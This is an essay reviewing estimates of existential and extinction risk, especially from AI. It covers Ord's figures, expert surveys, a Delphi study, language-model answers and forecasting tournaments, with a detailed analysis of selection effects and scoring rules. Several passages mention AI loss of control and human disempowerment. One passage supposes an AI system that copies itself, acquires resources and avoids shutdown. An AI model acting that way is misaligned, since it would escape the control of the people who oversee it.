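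In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. His estimate includes collapses that leave many survivors, though people sometimes quote it as a 50% chance of extinction. Rees also publicly bet that by 2020 bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event. COVID-19 caused far more, but Rees was right only if the virus came from a laboratory, which investigators have not settled.

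### Ord's one in six

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the most detailed set of estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He attributed nearly all of this risk to AI (1 in 10), engineered pandemics (1 in 30), unforeseen dangers (1 in 30) and other man-made dangers, including molecular manufacturing (1 in 50). He estimated the risk from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, and the risk from natural dangers at about 1 in 10,000, based on how long humanity has survived.

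In a 2020 interview, Ord explained the figure for AI as the product of two judgements:

50% (people build something more intelligent than humanity this century) × 20% (humanity then loses control of its future) = 10%

The 50% roughly matched surveys of AI researchers. To support the 20%, Ord argued that people control the Earth because of their mental abilities, so they could lose that control to something with greater ones. Nobody yet knew how to make such a system share human values or obey people reliably. These are good reasons to think the danger is real, but they support an estimate of 5% or 50% almost as well as one of 20%.

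Ord offered no such calculation for engineered pandemics, but pointed to laboratory escapes, the Soviet weapons programme and how quickly new techniques become available to more people. It would be hard to reach even a 1% risk with the smaller epidemics that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had in mind, so Ord's 1 in 30 must come mostly from much worse pathogens.

Ord assumed in his estimates that people will respond to the dangers as they become clearer. Without that response, he thought the total risk would be nearer 1 in 3. He also warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range of about 3% to 30%.

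In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw some changes that raised the risk and others that lowered it, and he gave no new figures. He thought language models might be easier to align than the systems he had expected, because they learn from human writing, but companies were competing harder to build them. AI has advanced so far since 2020 that his 50% now looks low. Raising it to 95% and keeping the 20% would put the risk from AI at 19%.

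*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on how much AI risk a society should accept, gives Ord's 1 in 6 as the probability of human extinction by 2100. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction, so his probability of extinction must be lower.

Some AI researchers now give figures as high as Ord's for a worse outcome over a much shorter period. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in substance that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn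 Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero. Because the range is so wide, a writer can find an expert to support almost any number. A survey at least prevents the writer from choosing which experts to quote.

### The Oxford poll of 2008

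In an informal questionnaire at the 2008 conference in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants for their best guess about disasters before 2100. These are the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
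| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | – | – | 19% |

The 19% is the median answer to a separate question, not a sum of the rows above it. Participants also suggested dangers that were not on the list, including a totalitarian world government, ecological collapse and physics experiments.

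Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, but some participants may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. They also expected biases such as unpacking, in which people give a category a higher probability once its parts are listed, and availability, in which an event seems more likely because examples come easily to mind. Examples would have come very easily to the participants, who had just spent up to four days hearing about catastrophes.

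Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many people answered. The poll is most useful as a record of what interested specialists believed in 2008, when they thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to cause human extinction. It can't show whether they were right. The participants thought a natural pandemic would probably kill more than a million people, and COVID-19 has since done so, but one such event is little evidence of whether their estimates of the probability of extinction were accurate.

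### Early surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of computer scientists about AI takeover date back to the early 1970s, when the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 of them. About half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the first of the modern surveys, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of people to assume that machines will one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% between five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The groups' answers differed greatly.

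| Group | People invited | Share who answered | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | about 250 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| All four | 549 | 31% | 18% |

The overall mean of 18% is close to the answers of the two conference groups because a much larger share of their members replied. Müller or both authors had organised or hosted those conferences, so the participants knew who was asking. If every group had replied at the same rate and each group's mean had stayed the same, the overall mean would have been about 12%.

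Some people also refused to respond because of their opinions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI who had spoken at one of the conferences, wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To find out whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to reply, and three did. These three did not generally expect advanced AI later than the other respondents, but they are too few to show whether non-respondents as a group differed. Müller and Bostrom also compared only their dates, not their views on catastrophe.

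Katja Grace, of the research organisation AI Impacts, has led a series of larger surveys since 2016. The organisers invite everyone who has recently published at leading AI conferences, so they do not decide who counts as an expert. The median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A different team surveyed 524 researchers in 2019 and found a median of 2%.

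### The survey of 2,778 researchers

The 2023 survey is the largest published in the series. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In October 2023 they wrote to authors from six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 people, 15% of those contacted, took part. Everyone answered the question about extremely bad outcomes, and each person also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

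The most general of the three questions asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

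This spread explains the gap between the median and the mean. Nobody can answer less than 0%, so a researcher who thinks AI is harmless can be at most five percentage points below the median, while a very worried one can be 65 or 90 points above it. Five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would have the same median and mean as the 1,321 researchers. If the last person changed 65% to 99%, the median would stay at 5% but the mean would rise to 23%.

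Neither the median nor the mean is a better measure of the danger. The median is the answer of a researcher in the middle of the field, while the mean gives every researcher's number equal weight, however extreme it is. A small change in the answers can also move the median a lot, because people tend to give round numbers. On the general question, 47% of researchers gave 10% or more. If another 4% of researchers had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have risen from 5% to 10%. On one of the other two questions, 51% gave at least 10%, and the median was 10%.

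The general question had no time limit and covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The median was also 5% for a version limited to the next hundred years. The same researchers would therefore presumably have given a lower probability for extinction from AI in the next few decades.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, even though they came to expect advanced AI sooner. Their combined 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 forecast.

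Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. The researchers' combined forecast for machines that could do every *occupation* was 2116, almost 70 years later than their forecast for machines that could do every *task*, although the two achievements are nearly the same. The researchers also expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing mathematical problem. According to the Los Angeles Times, people already use AI to solve mathematical problems that have been open for decades. If specialists can be so wrong about the next few years of their own subject, their 5% estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment should not be treated as a measurement.

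The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers in October 2026. More than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* In a 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Although the shares are similar, they do not show that opinion has stayed the same, because "catastrophe" may include much smaller disasters. The largest group in the 2026 survey, 38%, thought the main danger of the next ten years was people using AI maliciously.

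### Who is asked and who answers

People who work on preventing catastrophe give much higher numbers than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, before a small summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median of the 59 published answers was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in the 2023 survey. The leaders' question covered every cause, not only AI, but this explains little of the gap if they thought AI was the main danger. Several distinguished between extinction and disempowerment, including one who put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely.

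| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience of a public event at Harvard University | between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |

The Harvard figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the general question from the 2023 survey. They are the audience's answers before the event. People who attend an event about extinction from AI are likely to be worried about it already. Similarly, three-quarters of the people who answered a survey on how AI would progress in 2025 gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, while 38% of researchers in 2023 gave them at least 10%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of the results, describes the typical forecaster as a junior AI professional with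 views common in the AI safety community.

Surveys of experts can have a selection effect, meaning that the way people come to be in the sample is related to the opinion being measured. This can begin when people choose their careers, since those who think AI may kill everyone have more reason to work on safety than those who think the idea is absurd. Researchers who build AI are not a neutral sample either, because people who come to think the work is too dangerous may leave. For example, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future, so a survey of the company's staff would no longer include him.

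Organisers can introduce a further selection effect by choosing whom to invite. In 2021 two teams separately surveyed AI safety researchers at overlapping lists of organisations. One team asked about catastrophe from AI systems that did not do what people intended, and the median answer was 30%. The other asked about any existential catastrophe from AI, including through misuse. This question was broader, so the median should have been higher, but it was 10%. Among respondents who named their employer, five of 27 in the first survey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, compared with one of 43 in the second. The institute's staff gave a mean of about 80% in the first survey. They cannot account for the whole difference, because the other respondents who named an employer still gave a mean of 28%. But a few people from one organisation can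 considerably change the result of a small survey.

Finally, the people who reply may differ from those who do not, and this can distort the mean a lot before it affects the median. Suppose that a fifth of 20,000 researchers are worried and would answer 30%, while the rest would answer 3%, so that the true mean is 8.4%. If 30% of the worried group reply but only about 11% of the others do, the overall response rate is 15%, as in the 2023 survey, and the mean among those who reply is 13.8%. The median is still 3%, because most of those who reply are not worried.

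In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that the 2023 survey probably did not greatly over-represent people with a special interest in the subject. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the organisers offered payment to attract people without such an interest. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have dropped out on reaching the questions about extinction. Only 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of AI smarter than people. Among those who had thought little or very little about these effects, the median estimate of the risk was also 5%.

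That last result is good evidence that the 5% estimate did not come from committed campaigners. It is weaker evidence about the 85% of researchers who did not take part, since some may have recognised the organisers or ignored the survey for unrecorded reasons. Grace found that women replied about a third less often than average and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimate.

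People who study a danger may worry about it because they know more, so selection does not prove that the more worried group is wrong. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had encountered few of the main ideas in AI safety. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so a single survey can't show how much their knowledge added to their worry.

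### The Delphi study

Experts may also disagree because they misunderstand the question or don't know one another's reasons. To reduce this kind of disagreement, Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In this method, experts answer anonymously, read the other participants' answers and reasons, and can then change their own. In late 2025, 272 experts answered three rounds of questions about 24 risks from AI.

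The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. With practical and affordable precautions, that figure fell to 12%, but none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

These percentages are far higher than the 5% from AI researchers, but they refer to much smaller disasters. A risk counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina exceeded. The experts could also count harm that is hard to measure, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The study's estimates could therefore all be correct even if human extinction is almost impossible.

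The study also has a selection effect, because experts estimated the severity of risks only in their own field. A specialist in cyberattacks may know more about them than other people do, or may have chosen the field because cyberattacks seemed so dangerous. When all the experts could choose their top concerns from the whole list, excessive reliance on AI came eighth, although the specialists had ranked it twentieth for severity. Exchanging reasons can correct misunderstandings, but it cannot add the views of people who were not on the panel.

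### The answers of 241 language models

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word. Each model answered five times at every level of reasoning it offered. At the models' default settings, the median answer was 10.0% and the mean 10.2%. The middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. When the models were asked for the most likely cause, 88% of their answers were loss of control.

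Agreement among the 241 forecasters is less impressive than it would be if they had worked separately, because their individual mistakes would then tend to cancel out. Developers train language models on much of the same text, including books and articles about AI risk and probably the published results of the 2023 survey. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Developers also train models to give measured answers, and 10% is a convenient round number between the researchers' median and their mean.

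A formula shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose that n estimates have errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The average of all n is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is fewer than ten. Nobody can measure the real correlation, because that would require knowing the true risk.

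Models that cost more to use, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, and this is harder to explain as simple copying. A typical model's estimate rose from 7% at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. Kauk thinks more capable models may judge their own abilities better, but the data do not show this. Those models may instead have absorbed more of what worried people have written. Having models reason more barely changed their estimates, as one might expect if they were mostly repeating a familiar number.

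The formula also applies to people. Ord began with the opinions of AI researchers when he estimated the risk from AI, and many of the safety leaders who answered the survey in 2026 have read Ord's and Bostrom's books. If those books contain a mistake about AI, surveying more of their readers won't correct it.

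## Forecasting tournaments and panels

In most surveys, people give their opinion once and aren't rewarded for accuracy. In a forecasting tournament, they spend weeks or months on the questions, read one another's reasons and can win money. The organisers can also compare short-range forecasts with what happened, which is seldom possible with a survey about extinction.

### How the 2022 tournament worked

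The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute recruited the experts by advertising and by contacting universities, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. The 59 questions covered AI, disease, nuclear weapons, climate and related subjects, and many required separate forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

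The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. Later they joined teams, tried to persuade one another and revised their forecasts. Each team wrote a shared page giving the best argument for its median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower ones, and the main points of disagreement.

The institute could score forecasts for the next few years in the usual way, by comparing them with events. A common rule charges a forecaster who states a probability q a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. If the forecaster really believes the probability is p, the expected penalty is

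p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Only the second term depends on the stated number, and it is zero when q equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The rule works badly for extinction. A forecaster would have to wait until 2100 for a reward, and nobody could collect one for correctly predicting extinction. It also penalizes errors in small probabilities very little. Someone who believes 3% but writes 0.38% adds only 0.0007 to the expected penalty, on a scale that runs to 1.

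Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary tournaments are unsuited to the subject for such reasons. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predict what the other superforecasters and experts will say, and the most accurate of these predictions win. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to look for it too. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested the idea on questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a third group with neither kind of scoring.

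That experiment could not show whether the method works for events decades away. If most participants share a mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards those who predict it. The institute also gave prizes for persuasive written reasons, so participants had some incentive to argue well even about questions nobody could settle.

### Superforecasters and experts

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. As usual, a catastrophe means that more than 10% of people die, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 are left.

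| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The expert figures for AI come from about 30 AI specialists, and those for pathogens from biorisk specialists. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI. Like many respondents to the Oxford poll, they apparently thought AI could kill people who would survive a nuclear war.

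The forecasts for 2050 are more relevant to the coming decades than those for 2100. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, reports that the median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03% and the median AI expert at 1.1%. For 2030, the figures were 0.0001% (one in a million) and 0.02%. Superforecasters therefore placed less than a tenth of this century's risk before 2050, while the experts placed over a third there.

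The two groups disagreed about engineered pathogens in a different way. Their forecasts of a catastrophe were within a factor of four of each other, so most of the hundredfold gap between their extinction forecasts must come from how likely they thought such a catastrophe was to end in extinction. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of that chance, about one in 80 for the superforecasters and one in three for the experts. The superforecasters' answer fits better with the obstacles to killing everyone, such as isolated communities and partial immunity, but the experts may have been thinking of pathogens designed to overcome those obstacles.

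The experts' 1% is also weak evidence because it comes from so few people. The institute's funders worried that discussing how to end humanity with a pathogen would produce dangerous ideas, so participants answered these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament and gave no reasons. According to Williams, 14 biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, answered the first survey and only seven answered the last. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly, perhaps only because the more worried experts stayed.

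Estimates also varied within each group. The five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts. The 16 best-scoring superforecasters had a median of 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Someone who trusts reciprocal scoring could take this as a reason to prefer the lower estimates.

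Superforecasters may have scored higher simply because they knew one another's views. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, and they were better only at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. People with unusual opinions may also lose points by assuming that others share them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried the other participants were. They could have made this mistake whether or not they were right about AI.

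### Four months of argument

Neither group changed the other's views much, which is surprising if people revise their beliefs as Bayes' theorem requires. Participants who start with different credences may still disagree after exchanging arguments they already know, but the disagreement of dozens of capable people is also evidence, and few participants treated it that way. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely because they did not expect to be embarrassed by a result soon. They note in support that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

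The format probably contributed too. Participants who commented on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* described teams of a dozen mostly anonymous people, hastily written notes, and replies that often took more than a week. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast. *The extinction tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, who complained that the discussion was spread too thinly over the 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, although he saw only a small part of the tournament. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype.

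The experts dropped out more often than the superforecasters (51% against 19%). The expert sample was also unusual from the start. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, and that community has long paid particular attention to extinction. The gap between the groups' forecasts therefore partly reflects a difference between people who chose to study extinction and people who chose forecasting as a hobby or job. We can't infer from it what a typical virologist or computer scientist believes.

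The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mostly about what would happen after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, and less about whether it would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as much as that would. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, which narrowed the gap from a factor of about nine to a factor of six. On the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%.

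The two groups agreed more about what to do. Both said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 to be divided between the dangers. A superforecaster can think, without contradiction, that extinction from AI is very unlikely and that society spends too little on preventing it.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023, the institute recruited 22 people for a smaller project to test whether better conversations would bring people closer to agreement. It was an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject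 well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended some of the concerned participants.

Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic worked for 80 hours and the typical concerned participant for 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum and held regular one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project used a narrower definition than most writers do: extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years, so a permanent AI dictatorship over billions of people would not count.

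| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The lowest starting estimate was one in a billion, so the sceptics' estimates differed from one another by a larger factor than the two groups' medians did. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the discussions themselves changed estimates even less than the table suggests.

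Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because Rosenberg and colleagues judged that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned participants' position left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right. The concerned participants had begun their own summary with that claim. Nate Soares made the same argument against multiplying the steps to catastrophe, and a sceptic who missed it would have missed a large part of the case for concern.

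The groups also mostly agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

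Many sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. They also thought that killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI. The concerned participants reasoned from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and expected AI more intelligent than us to be just as dangerous to us. The two groups still disagreed when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, rather than everyone. The sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned participants' was 32%.

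The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. This set is much broader than existential catastrophe, so the sceptics do not necessarily expect extinction later. But people who put the risk by 2100 near 0.1% can still be quite pessimistic about where AI will lead.

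### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, while several more years of progress without such a system would make the concerned participants less worried.

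Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to even this question would, on average, close only 5% of the gap between sceptics and concerned participants. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Arithmetic partly explains why the effect is so small. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after learning the answer to a question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative question for a sceptic who starts at 1%. The sceptic thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening, and would move to 3.37% if it did and 0.41% if it did not, which still averages 1%. A concerned participant who starts at 25% might have a different question, also about an event with a 20% chance, that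 would lower their estimate to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not.

The same rule limits how far an event can raise a forecaster's estimate. Because no estimate can fall below zero, the estimate after an event can be at most the present one divided by the chance of the event. A sceptic at 0.12% who gives some event a 20% chance cannot consistently plan to go above 0.6% if it happens. Only an event that the sceptic thought had a chance of 0.6% or less could justify a rise to 20%. A sceptic can therefore be open to changing their mind and still regard every likely observation as weak evidence. A very unlikely event could raise the sceptic's estimate a lot, but the project ranked questions by their average effect, which gives little weight to such events.

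The groups also wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned participants were mostly about alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Questions about near-term economic effects and many of the usual measures of AI ability were not very informative for either group. One question that was informative for both was whether their own peers would change their minds. People may reasonably treat a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but a whole group can also keep its view because each member is waiting for the others to change theirs.

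### Checking the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (the 172 apparently counts different dates separately). Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

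| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had expected this in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

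If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by 65 to 1, the product of the ratios between the columns. But all four depend on how quickly language models improved, so anyone who got one wrong was likely to get the others wrong. Treating them as a single surprise still favours the experts, by a factor of between two and four.

The forecasters who expected fast progress were right about AI but wrong about climate technology, where the experts' forecasts were further off than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year; superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

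Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which is a good reason to give group medians more weight than any one forecaster's number.

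Individual forecasters did not, however, beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster can score well on such questions by expecting the near future to resemble the recent past. That assumption is useful for most three-year forecasts, but a good score based on it is only weak evidence that the forecaster would recognise the approach of something unprecedented.

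The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their views on the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

### Should superforecasters get the last word?

Before these results, there was a simple case for preferring the superforecasters' 1% to the experts' 6%. Superforecasters had proved they could predict world events, while experts often benefit professionally when their subject seems important. If general forecasting skill carries over to distant and unfamiliar events, the lower number should be closer to the truth.

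The accuracy check removes much of the support for trusting the superforecasters over the experts. The superforecasters had no overall advantage on questions about the next three years, and they did worse on AI, where the two groups disagreed most about extinction. Their established record comes mainly from questions about politics and economics that resolve within two years. Nobody has shown that this skill extends to forecasts 80 years ahead, and in the tournament, short-range accuracy did not correlate with participants' long-range forecasts.

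This does not show that the experts' estimates are right. Thirty-eight questions are a small sample, and most of the participants may have been similarly skilled, which would make any correlation hard to detect. Predicting that AI will do well at mathematics is also different from predicting that it will kill everyone. The superforecasters' figure was 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070, so one who accepted that AI was advancing faster than expected could move from 0.225% to 1% without agreeing with the experts about what AGI would do.

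Other forecasters with good records gave higher estimates. *The extinction tournament* reports that users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI at 6% in summer 2022, almost three times the superforecasters' figure, and at 15% a year later. Many Metaculus users are interested in existential risk, so selection may explain part of the difference. But their record makes it harder to argue that skilled forecasters generally think the risk is tiny. When the institute asked a few tournament participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most kept their earlier forecasts.

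Survival to 2100 would not settle the dispute either. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not cause extinction by then, and the AI experts gave 97%. If it does not, someone who started with equal credence in the two views should end with 50.7% credence in the superforecasters' view. Earlier events will be more informative. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

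### The expert panel in 2026

Forecasts from a 2022 tournament don't reflect developments in AI since then. The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can tell whether opinions have changed or the results differ only because different people responded.

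Superforecasters have moved closer to experts on how much AI will matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), respondents rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who had also answered in summer 2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

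Forecasters may still be underestimating near-term AI progress. In spring 2026, both groups expected that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete software tasks that take people about three and a half hours, with 80% reliability. METR had already measured a model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

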